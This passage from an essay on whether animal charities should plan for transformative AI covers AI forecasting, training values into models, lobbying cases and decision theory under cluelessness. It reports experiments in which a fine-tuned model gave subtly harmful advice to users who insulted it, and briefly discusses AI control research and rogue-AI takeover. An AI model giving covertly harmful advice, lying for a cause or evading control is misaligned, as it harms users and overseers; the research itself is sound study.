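| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
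| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so one year of results did not show which group had the better long-range view.

A much bolder forecast was also fairly accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed their scenario described, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six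 to eighteen.

But the same forecasters' dates are unstable. In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November both thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues made that change mainly because of METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. They were right to respond to evidence, but a charity that had built a five-year plan on their February dates would have had to rewrite it before the end of the year.

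AI advanced in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

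Experts and superforecasters on the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2030. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027 and 40% for 2030. Under this rule, a forecaster can score well without having foreseen what AI would do. Mayland's 2027 forecast will probably look excellent, because the Clay Institute cannot accept the solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 until September 2028 at the earliest.

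Forecasts of AI's abilities one or two years ahead have been useful, at least to people who extended the recent trend and followed the field. Most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and the errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast.

### Forecasting what AI will do to society

Someone working on a cause mostly needs to know how AI will affect prices, jobs, laws and habits. The last two rows of the table show how hard these effects are to forecast, even a year ahead. The 421 forecasters predicted roughly how good AI would get, but they underestimated how much people would pay for it by almost half and expected three times as much public worry as pollsters found. Most forecasters did expect AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd confirms that they were right. But they were largely predicting no change, so their success is only weak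 evidence that they could tell when a change was coming.

Mayland argues that AI gains abilities quickly but that people put them to use slowly. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027, but Mayland expected only 2.2%, because a company has to deal with cities and regulators one at a time. An egg company or a health ministry may adopt AI just as unevenly.

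Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about its effects. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy, both overall and if AI progress by 2030 turned out slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. Even then, economists expected economic growth of only about 3.5% a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Both changes would be large, but they have precedents in the twentieth century.

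Most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy came from different views of what very capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the argument unsettled. The economists' forecast that growth would only double if AI could do nearly everything is also hard to reconcile with the definition of transformative AI. Either the economy would be much harder to transform than many AI forecasters believe, or the economists haven't taken the rapid case seriously. Karger and colleagues mention theoretical models in which automating research makes growth keep accelerating. Nobody has yet been able to test either view.

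Opinions about AI's importance are also changing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 how AI would rank among historical technologies by 2040. Superforecasters most often compared it to the credit card in the first survey and to electricity in the second.

None of these forecasts concerns farmed animals, malaria or schools. To predict how transformative AI will affect hens, an advocate has to combine forecasts of AI's abilities, the economy and what people will want to eat. Forecasts of AI's abilities have a fair record over a year or two, but economic and dietary forecasts have hardly any record for changes on this scale. The part of premise 1 about prediction is mostly right for the period after the transition, but too strong for the next few years.

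### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who had begun to work on AI risk, proposed a partial remedy he calls "nearcasting". It involves asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if the vote were held today. Nearcasting lets people work through one concrete case without estimating when AI will arrive.

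Karnofsky's example is an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it roughly as companies trained models at the time, by having people approve or disapprove of what it did on many different tasks. They could delay by 6 to 24 months for safety without a rival overtaking them. With these details fixed, one can ask what Magma should test, whom it should tell and what it should do with its system. One can then ask how the real world is likely to differ from the example and whether that changes the answers.

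The same method works for other causes. An animal charity could suppose that the transition starts in 2028, with today's AI companies, egg producers, trade rules and training methods still in place. It could then list the decisions of that year that would affect animals, such as what a leading developer writes in its model's principles or whether a government protects farm subsidies. For each decision, it could check whether it could reach the people who would make it. The exercise is most realistic if the transition comes early, because less will have changed by then. An early transition would also leave people the least time to think once it began.

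Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways later, and noted that people reason badly about imaginary futures. A nearcast also stops at the start of the transition. It can help an advocate find a decision to influence, but it can't show what that decision would lead to ten years later.

AI itself might help with forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a party will win an election. It is less clear how well they answer conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. People trying to influence AI need answers to conditional questions. For example, a charity choosing whether to lobby a developer needs to know how the future would differ if the lobbying worked, not just what will happen anyway.

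### Whether trained values last

Some animal advocates hope to influence AI directly by getting developers to train models that care about animals. Lizka and West ask whether the change would last into later and stronger models, whether the values of AI systems would decide what happens to animals, and whether the result would be good.

Lizka and West see two ways a change might last. Developers might keep the same written principles and tests, or copy them into whatever training method comes next. Today's models might also generate training data that passes on their attitudes to later models. Lizka and West find both arguments fragile, partly because a developer can drop anything that annoys its customers, such as a model's refusal to explain how to cook veal. They expect a developer's long-term commitment, or a regulation, to last longer than a change to one model's principles.

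In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested an easier requirement, that trained values hold up across different situations within a single model. They trained an older version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. If the same holds for concern for animals, advocates would achieve more by giving a model reasons to care about animals than by training it on approved answers about hens.

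Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, because they found methods that carried over well in particular tests, while Lindsey was describing what often happens across a company's work. Anthropic controls the whole training process and has every reason to want it to work, so an outside charity that persuades a developer to add some material about animals should expect no better results.

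In *Document-tuning for robust alignment to animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether a model could be trained to show compassion for animals. They trained it on 3,000 synthetic documents and then gave it 26 questions about situations in which animals could come to harm. It scored 77%, against 40% for a model trained on examples of conversations. It also showed more compassion for people and did no worse on standard safety tests. But when they then trained the model on ordinary, unrelated instructions, the advantage shrank, and after 5,000 examples it was gone. Developers routinely give models far more further training than that, so a value instilled this way would last through a model's training, and into its successors, only if the developer wanted to preserve it.

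Writing stories might be an easier way to influence future AIs. In a footnote to their review, Lizka tentatively guesses that stories about benevolent agents who work for harmony between humanity and other beings are about as likely to make future AIs friendly to animals as direct changes to their training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives this idea some support. It trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character was insulted and then began to give subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave such advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations.

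So fewer than 2% of the stories were enough to change how the model treated people who had nothing to do with them. However, the researchers trained the model on these stories last, after its other training. An advocate's stories would be a tiny part of the text that a developer uses early on, and much more training would follow. The experiments with animal documents suggest that this later training might remove the stories' effect.

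### Whether those values would matter, and help

Laboratory tests can't settle whether AI values will decide what happens to animals. Lizka and West compare AI systems to farmers. A farmer who becomes fonder of animals still has to sell eggs at a price shops will pay, and a kinder farm without outside support may go out of business. Competition between AI systems could eliminate kindness in the same way if it puts them at a disadvantage. People might also remain in charge, in which case the views of governments and companies would matter more than those of the AIs. Or farming might end before AI systems make the important decisions. Lizka and West worry that too many plans assume a single AI agent whose values shape everything, perhaps because that is the easiest case to imagine.

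Lizka and West are also unsure that the result would be good. If animal farming would otherwise end because something cheaper replaced it, an AI with firm views on how farmers should treat hens might keep some farms going in order to run them properly. Specific values might also interfere if AI later helped people reason better about morality. For these reasons, they prefer teaching AI broad values over rules about particular animals. They think the work may be worthwhile for people who are well placed to do it, but wouldn't move resources to it from other promising projects.

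*Story Imprinting* raises a more practical worry, that a model may learn something its teacher did not intend. In one experiment, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only their body language hinted that they disliked them. The model still became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. In another, the model picked up habits and moral beliefs more readily from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones. A story in which a kind vet lies to a farmer to save a calf might therefore teach a model to care about calves, or to lie to people for a good cause. An advocate who can't predict which lesson the model will learn does not have influence over AI in the sense used here, even if the story changes the model.

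Advocates can therefore change how today's models respond to questions about animals, but nobody has shown that such a change lasts or that it would help animals after a transition. This part of premise 1 has been neither proven nor disproven. The best hope is that developers choose to keep a value through every later stage of training, which depends more on persuading companies than on finding the right training data.

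### The determinist case

Persuading companies would achieve little if AI would develop the same way whatever they chose. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argues roughly this in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It holds that inventions mostly follow from what earlier inventions have made possible. As evidence, it notes that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same things. It argues that if one inventor or country declines to build something useful, another soon will. Mechanize concludes that AI able to replace workers entirely is bound to come, because it will be worth far more than AI that merely assists them. The company hopes to profit from this outcome, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't make it wrong.

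There is good evidence of simultaneous discovery. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and somebody would have invented it at about that time even without them. But this evidence doesn't show who would own the networks, what calls would cost or whether a government would listen in, which are the sorts of effects that people working on a cause care about.

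Governments and the public have also slowed or redirected many technologies. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighboring Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born.

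A determinist can reply that these technologies were easy to give up. Italy could burn gas, refrigerators could use other chemicals, and few people wanted a clone. AI offers enormous wealth and military power that no substitute would provide. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they also give a country a great advantage that nothing else can replace. In 1988, the countries that Tetlock and colleagues considered plausible candidates to join the declared nuclear powers included Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Brazil. By 2022 only India, Pakistan and North Korea had joined. Sweden and Brazil had abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes.

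Nuclear weapons show that even a technology of great military value can spread slowly when powerful governments want it to, although no one stopped the first bomb from being built. They do not prove that countries could restrain AI. Bombs need rare materials and large factories, which inspectors can look for, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Training the most powerful models does take huge data centres, which are easier to find than copies of a model.

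Some determinists about AI are also unsure about its timing or effects. Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another founder, which put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 at about 50%, even if AI could broadly replace human labour. Someone who is unsure whether explosive growth will happen can hardly be sure that no law or campaign could affect the outcome.

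People can also change who gains from a technology without stopping it. Lizka and West mention American dockworkers whose union contracts have kept many of them on the payroll after machines took over their work. The machines came anyway, as a determinist would expect, but the contracts changed what happened to the workers. An animal charity may likewise be able to influence who gains from transformative AI, even if it can't influence when it arrives.

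### Pressure on governments and companies

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Technology companies had lobbied for a single national approach. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child safety groups and many state legislators. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Outside pressure had changed what Congress did, but it did not settle the matter. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

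California then passed one of the laws that the ban would have blocked. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, after strong opposition from the industry. In September 2025 he signed a narrower one, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves out most of what opponents disliked in the vetoed bill, which would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

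OpenAI made a similar concession. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, academics and charities objected and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and it credited talks with the two attorneys general. The company still restructured that October. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board, but critics doubted that this gave it real control.

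A broader appeal had less effect. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and more than 100,000 other people soon did too. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was speeding up a year later.

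The pressure worked when it targeted a decision that someone was already due to make, and when officials with legal powers agreed with the campaigners. The cage-ban campaigners won their ruling against the European Commission in November 2026 in much the same way, by holding it to a promise it had already made. None of the successes noticeably changed how fast AI developed. The statement on superintelligence called directly for a change in that pace, which no single official could have granted.

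These are well-known cases, and people remember campaigns that won. Many more groups have surely asked a legislator or a company for something and received no answer. The cases show that influence is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

### What a small organisation can expect

Humanity as a whole can influence AI. It has limited other dangerous technologies, and a few governments could slow AI sharply by restricting the data centres it depends on. No small organisation can do this itself. It would have to persuade those governments, in competition with some of the richest companies in the world, and it would usually be one of thousands trying to influence them. For a charity with a dozen staff, premise 1 is close to true if it refers to when transformative AI arrives or to the general course of its development.

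It is less true of particular laws. Encode, a policy nonprofit with only a few full-time staff, was one of the sponsors of California's 2025 law, which means it helped draft the bill and find support for it. It therefore had far more effect than its size would suggest. Its counterfactual impact is still hard to judge, because other groups sponsored the bill too, the senator who introduced it had already written the one that Newsom vetoed, and Newsom had asked a group of experts what should replace that bill. California might well have passed something similar without Encode, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

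When many organisations help shape a law, none should get credit for all of it, but each may still have had some effect. The best evidence of one group's influence would be a detail in the text that only that group asked for. An animal charity could look for chances to add such details, since few other groups are likely to raise the interests of animals when legislators or developers write rules for AI. Adding a sentence on a subject nobody else has mentioned may be easier than winning a change that large companies are spending money to oppose, though the sentence may do very little if nobody enforces it.

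A small organisation's best chance of influence is over how AI affects its own cause. For example, farm ministers and state legislators would decide whether to ban cultivated meat. Animal advocates already know how to lobby them and don't need access to an AI company to do so. Such decisions also don't require forecasting far ahead, because a bill already before a legislature usually passes or fails within a year or two, and the better forecasts of AI have been useful over about that period.

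## Small chances of influence and effects of unknown direction

Under premise 2, people should give no weight to effects they cannot predict or bring about, so a small charity should ignore its slim chance of changing the course of AI. But the course of AI could determine what happens to more animals than have ever lived on farms. Anyone who defends premise 2 has to explain why a small chance of so large an effect shouldn't count, and what people should do when they might well have an effect but can't tell whether it would be good.

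### The expected-value objection

People usually compare uncertain benefits by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By this measure, a one in a million chance of helping ten trillion animals is worth as much as helping ten million animals for certain, so a charity whose quick and reliable work would help only five million should take the gamble.

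Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley explain in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* why the numbers might be that large. An astronomical number of people could exist in the future, and what happens to them matters just as much as what happens to people now. The three conclude that, in many situations, the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future, a view called strong longtermism. The same reasoning applies to animals. Someone who accepts it would object that premise 2 treats a small probability as zero, even though that probability should be multiplied by an enormous number.

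### How long a difference has to last

A defender of premise 2 could reply that hardly anything done today will still make a difference in a thousand years. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) tests this reply with a simple model. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in the developing world would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would have a tiny chance of averting a catastrophe that would end civilisation or permanently ruin it.

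If the research succeeds, the world is better from then on, but later events could cancel the difference. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, had the first catastrophe happened, intelligent life might have evolved again and rebuilt what was lost. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". The expected value of the research then has this form:

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

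Here p is the chance that the money averts the catastrophe, v(t) is how much better the world is in year t as a result, and r is the yearly rate of events that would cancel this difference. The probability that no such event has happened by year t is e^(−rt). If r is 1%, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.005% chance of lasting a thousand years.

When v is the same every year, the integral is v/r, so the research beats the health programmes if r is below p × v ÷ 10,000. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding the catastrophe is worth 10 billion years of healthy life every year. If $1 million has a one in a billion chance of averting it, the research does better if cancelling events happen less than once in 1,000 years on average. If the chance is one in a trillion, cancelling events must happen less than once in a million years.

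The result changes a great deal if civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed, because the volume it fills then grows with the cube of time. The integral becomes proportional to 1/r^4, so if r is a hundred times lower, the value at stake is 100 million times larger. Even a 1% chance that r is that low would account for nearly all of the expected value.

Tarsney concludes that the case for long-term work looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But he also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, long-term work owes its advantage largely to those probabilities. People who refuse to let such probabilities govern their choices therefore have a partial defence of premise 2. The defence is only partial because some chances of influencing AI are not minuscule, such as Encode's chance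 of affecting California's AI law, which was far higher than one in a billion.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a reason to think that r could be very low, which is that some states of the world persist once entered. Extinction is the plainest example, and a lock-in of some set of values or form of government might be another. A forum post, *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, adds that the world could enter some of these states quite soon. An advocate would then need to affect which state the world enters in the next few decades, but wouldn't need to forecast the year 3000. Ordinary projects such as corporate pledges don't bring about such lasting states, so they become obsolete much faster.

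### Harm as likely as benefit

Lizka and West answer the expected-value objection differently, arguing that an advocate might be about as likely to make the transformed world worse as to make it better. Suppose that lobbying an AI developer has a six-in-a-billion chance of improving that world for animals and a five-in-a-billion chance of making it worse by the same amount. Only the difference, one in a billion, counts in favour of lobbying. If the chances were exactly equal, the expected effect on that world would be zero, however large the future was. Near-term effects would then decide the matter, as premise 2 requires.

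But "about as easily" leaves room for a small difference in either direction. If the lobbying's chance of helping ten trillion animals exceeds its chance of harming them by even one in a billion, the expected benefit is equivalent to helping 10,000 animals. If the difference runs the other way, the expected harm is just as large. An advocate would need to know the direction, and nobody can estimate such chances to within one in a billion. Lizka and West's answer shows that people who raise the expected-value objection rely on a judgement about direction, and they should explain how they made it. But it doesn't show that the long-term effects cancel out.

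### Wanting to make a difference

Some people would turn down the gamble even if they were sure it had the higher expected value, because they don't want to spend a career or a donation on something that will almost certainly change nothing. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion, and it may explain some of the appeal of quick results. It is different from being cautious about how the world turns out, which means worrying most about catastrophes and is a reason to work on AI.

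The fear of achieving nothing can lead to worse outcomes when many people share it. Suppose 1,000 charities can each either help 2 animals for certain or take a 5% chance of helping 100. If they all choose the certain option, they help 2,000 animals. If they all take the chance and their outcomes are independent, about 50 succeed and help about 5,000 animals in total, and the total is almost certain to exceed 2,000.

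Efforts to influence AI are less independent than this. If AI would develop in the same way whatever anyone did, a thousand attempts to change its course would all fail. A donor can reasonably want to avoid putting the whole movement's money on one bet, but that is a reason to spread the money rather than to count the bet as worthless. Some people are averse to making no difference, and they may be entitled to act on that aversion with their own time. But it doesn't support premise 2, which is about how much effects matter rather than who causes them.

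### Cluelessness

The expected-value objection faces a harder problem when people probably do affect the future but can't tell in which direction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. The driver whose trip to work alters next year's rain has only the simple kind, because nothing suggests that the change is more likely to be bad than good. It therefore seems fair to treat such effects as cancelling out. In complex cluelessness, people have real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, and no idea how to weigh them.

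*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Bednets save a life for a few thousand dollars, so they seem far better. But saving lives may also increase the population. A larger population might speed up economic growth and new technology, or it might use up resources and make politics less stable. These later effects probably matter more in total than one child's life, and they could be good or bad overall.

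Kollin and colleagues doubt that a donor in this position can honestly name a single probability for each outcome. They instead represent the donor's beliefs with the set of all probabilities that fit the evidence. One option is better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set and better under some. If neither option is better in this sense, the donor can't rank them, and either choice is permissible as far as the total consequences go.

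They use made-up numbers to compare the two donations. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. The outcome for future generations is worth −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets.

| | Chance that resources run out | Expected score |
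|---|---|---|
| Wish | 30% | 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 |
| Nets, most hopeful case | 30% | 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15 |
| Nets, least hopeful case | 80% | 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60 |

The nets score between −60 and 15, and the wish scores 6, so neither option is better across the whole range. The nets score higher only if the chance that resources run out is below 36%, and the donor has no grounds for saying whether it is.

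This differs from a tie, in which a small improvement to either option would settle the choice. Doubling the value of the wish to the child would raise its score from 6 to 7, which is still between −60 and 15, so the donor still wouldn't know which option to choose. A slight extra reason to think that work on AI does good therefore can't rescue the expected-value objection.

### Unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that anyone who wants to do the most good for everybody is always in this position. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, bases the argument on unawareness. Nobody has thought of some possible futures, and people can imagine others only in outline. For example, "AI with the wrong aims takes over" could describe a world in which humans keep 1% of the reachable universe or one in which they keep nothing.

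The argument has three premises. First, people are justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if they have some reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value. Second, they have no such reason if their grasp of the consequences is vague enough. Third, everyone's grasp of the total consequences of any action is that vague. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other for the sake of its total consequences.

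An earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), applies this to AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have the wrong aims. DiGiovanni guesses that the work changes the chance of a rogue AI locking in its values by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the chance of fairly benevolent people locking in theirs by between −0.5 and +1 points. The work might backfire by making AI companies complacent or by drawing people away from better safety research. DiGiovanni admits to pulling these numbers "out of thin air", because no evidence supports anything more exact. Some estimates within these ranges imply that the work does good, and others that it does harm.

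Greaves and MacAskill's appeal to lock-in is meant to avoid this kind of problem, since an early lock-in would happen soon and its effects would last. DiGiovanni answers that moving the world towards the chosen state has to be good, and that the work has to move it there without doing something worse on the way. Suppose a project shifts ten percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent people, and one point from rogue AI to malevolent people. It still does harm overall if replacing rogue AI with malevolent people would be more than ten times as bad as replacing it with benevolent people would be good. Kollin and colleagues give everyday examples of how such projects could go wrong. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon.

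A more cautious plan is to build capacity by saving money, training people and doing research, and to leave the decisions to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni thinks this fails for much the same reason, because people understand the consequences of waiting just as vaguely as those of acting now. A growing movement attracts attention, changes what other people do, and may affect lock-in events in ways nobody intended. Donors who save their money also pass up opportunities that may not come again.

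DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness, because people have some information about the effects they are missing. For example, an advocate for the welfare of digital minds might discover that sympathy for AI systems could help a hostile one take over. That discovery should change the advocate's guess about what other effects remain undiscovered, but nobody can say by how much, and the changes may not cancel out.

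DiGiovanni also relies on the record of altruists discovering considerations that made seemingly good plans look bad. The questioner in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* doubts that DiGiovanni's examples include a case in which people went from being confident that something was good to being confident that it was bad. The questioner guesses that early campaigners on AI risk, for instance, were never confident that their work would help. If so, this record is evidence that people have often been unsure, but not that their best judgements tend to be overturned.

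Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since people also have incomplete models and face unknown possibilities in ordinary life, yet they aren't clueless about whether to wear a seat belt. DiGiovanni replies that the problem arises only when a verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In ordinary life people understand the relevant mechanisms and have seen similar choices turn out well, but neither is true of a world after transformative AI. Even today's models can surprise the people who train them, as the experiments in *Story Imprinting* showed.

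Some philosophers argue that saving a child from malaria is obviously better than granting a wish, so one of the argument's premises must be false. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can perceive the total consequences of an act, so this feeling of obviousness can't be tracking them. That may be right. People's certainty is surely about the effect on the child, and perhaps they could choose on that basis alone.

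### Bracketing

Bracketing is a decision rule under which a person sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues developed two versions.

Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the donation example, it drops future generations and keeps the two children, so the nets win by 10 to 1.

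Top-down bracketing compares options using the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear when their gains and losses are added together. An option wins if it does at least as well for each of these groups and better for at least one. In the donation example, the comparison is clear for either child alone and for both together, but adding future generations makes it unclear. The largest such group is the two children, so the nets win again.

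Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits, because people are usually, though not always, more clueless about later effects than earlier ones. A donor can tell that bed nets are good for children alive today but not how they will affect the world in 500 years, so under bracketing the donor should set the distant future aside.

Bracketing gives premise 2 the justification it was missing, but only for effects of unknown direction. It doesn't exclude effects just because they are unlikely. If an advocate had good reason to think that a law had a one in a million chance of helping ten trillion animals after the transition, and no comparable chance of hurting them, all of that expected benefit would still count under bracketing. Ignoring the period after the transition altogether therefore still requires premise 3.

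### Dominance and circles

The two versions disagree when effects are unclear for each person but clear for everybody together. Kollin and colleagues give a case with three people and a fact, X, about which the person choosing knows nothing at all. The names here are added:

| | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 |

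Whether or not X is true, option B produces a total of 20 and option A produces 11. Bottom-up bracketing still favors A. Nobody can say which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so the method leaves both out and ranks the options based only on Ann's single point. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is better however things turn out. Top-down bracketing favors B, because the comparison is clear for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer it for that reason.

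*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends choosing A. It argues that altruism is about what we owe to individuals rather than about totals. Ann has a complaint if the chooser picks B, while neither Ben nor Cal has a complaint about either choice, given what the chooser knows. This view is coherent but hard to accept in this case, because whoever picks A for Ann's sake knows for certain that either Ben or Cal will lose 20 points, but not which one.

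Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose again that nobody has any idea whether X is true:

| | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| Option B | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| Option C | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ben, so A ranks above B because it is better for Ann. It is also unclear whether B or C is better for Ben, so B ranks above C for the same reason. But Ben is better off with C than with A by 8 or 10 points, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2, so C ranks above A. The ranking is therefore circular.

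A donor with circular rankings can lose value for nothing. Suppose a donor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The donor holds A and can trade it now for a slightly worse version, which the donor still prefers to B. If the donor declines, they will be offered B and then C. Reasoning backwards, the donor expects that if they still hold A at the last step, they will trade it for C. They prefer B to C, so they expect to accept B at the step before. The choice today is therefore between the slightly worse A and B, and the donor takes the worse A, even though they could have kept the original by declining every trade.

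Kollin and colleagues answer that the donor should compare whole plans. The donor first rules out any plan that has a lower expected value than an available alternative under every probability assignment. Here that removes both versions of A, because C beats them. The donor then brackets, and chooses B over C. This order ensures that the donor never ends up with something clearly worse than what was available. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best version of the rule, and suspect it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when it should. Circles are a drawback of bracketing, but they seem tolerable for a charity that chooses between a few projects once a year.

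### What to set aside

A more practical difficulty is that bracketing's verdict depends on how one divides up the effects. DiGiovanni, an author of the bracketing paper, raised this doubt in 2025. A donor might say that nets clearly save lives and that their other effects are unclear. The donor could equally say that nets, by slightly raising the risk of extinction, clearly make one particular wonderful future less likely, and that their other effects, including the lives saved, are unclear. The first division favours nets and the second counts against them. Without a reason to prefer one division, donors can use bracketing to support whichever answer they already favoured.

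*Impartial Partially* replies that the natural way to divide effects is by person. We consider all the effects on each person and set aside only those people for whom it is unclear whether they would be better or worse off. A wonderful future then counts only through particular people whose prospects clearly get better or worse.

This works well for children who are alive now and less well for farmed animals. A hen lives for a year or two, so the hens that a new cage-free pledge would help in 2030 haven't hatched yet. The pledge will probably also affect which farms buy which chicks. If different hens exist with the pledge than without it, no particular hen is better off because of it, and there might be no benefit to count under a rule that considers each hen separately. Mogensen raises a similar worry about people. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time in place of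 individuals. An advocate could then ask whether life on Polish egg farms in 2030 would be better with the pledge, and it clearly would be.

Regions bring back some of the arbitrariness, because someone has to decide how large they are. The pledge clearly improves a region consisting of one farm in one year, but its effect is unclear if the region is the whole planet for the rest of the century. Small regions seem more natural, since pain happens to particular animals in particular places, and they keep known effects separate from unknown ones. But DiGiovanni doubts that the best-motivated kinds of bracketing will guide many real choices. A donation for nets is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and using small regions doesn't remove those effects.

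### Best guesses

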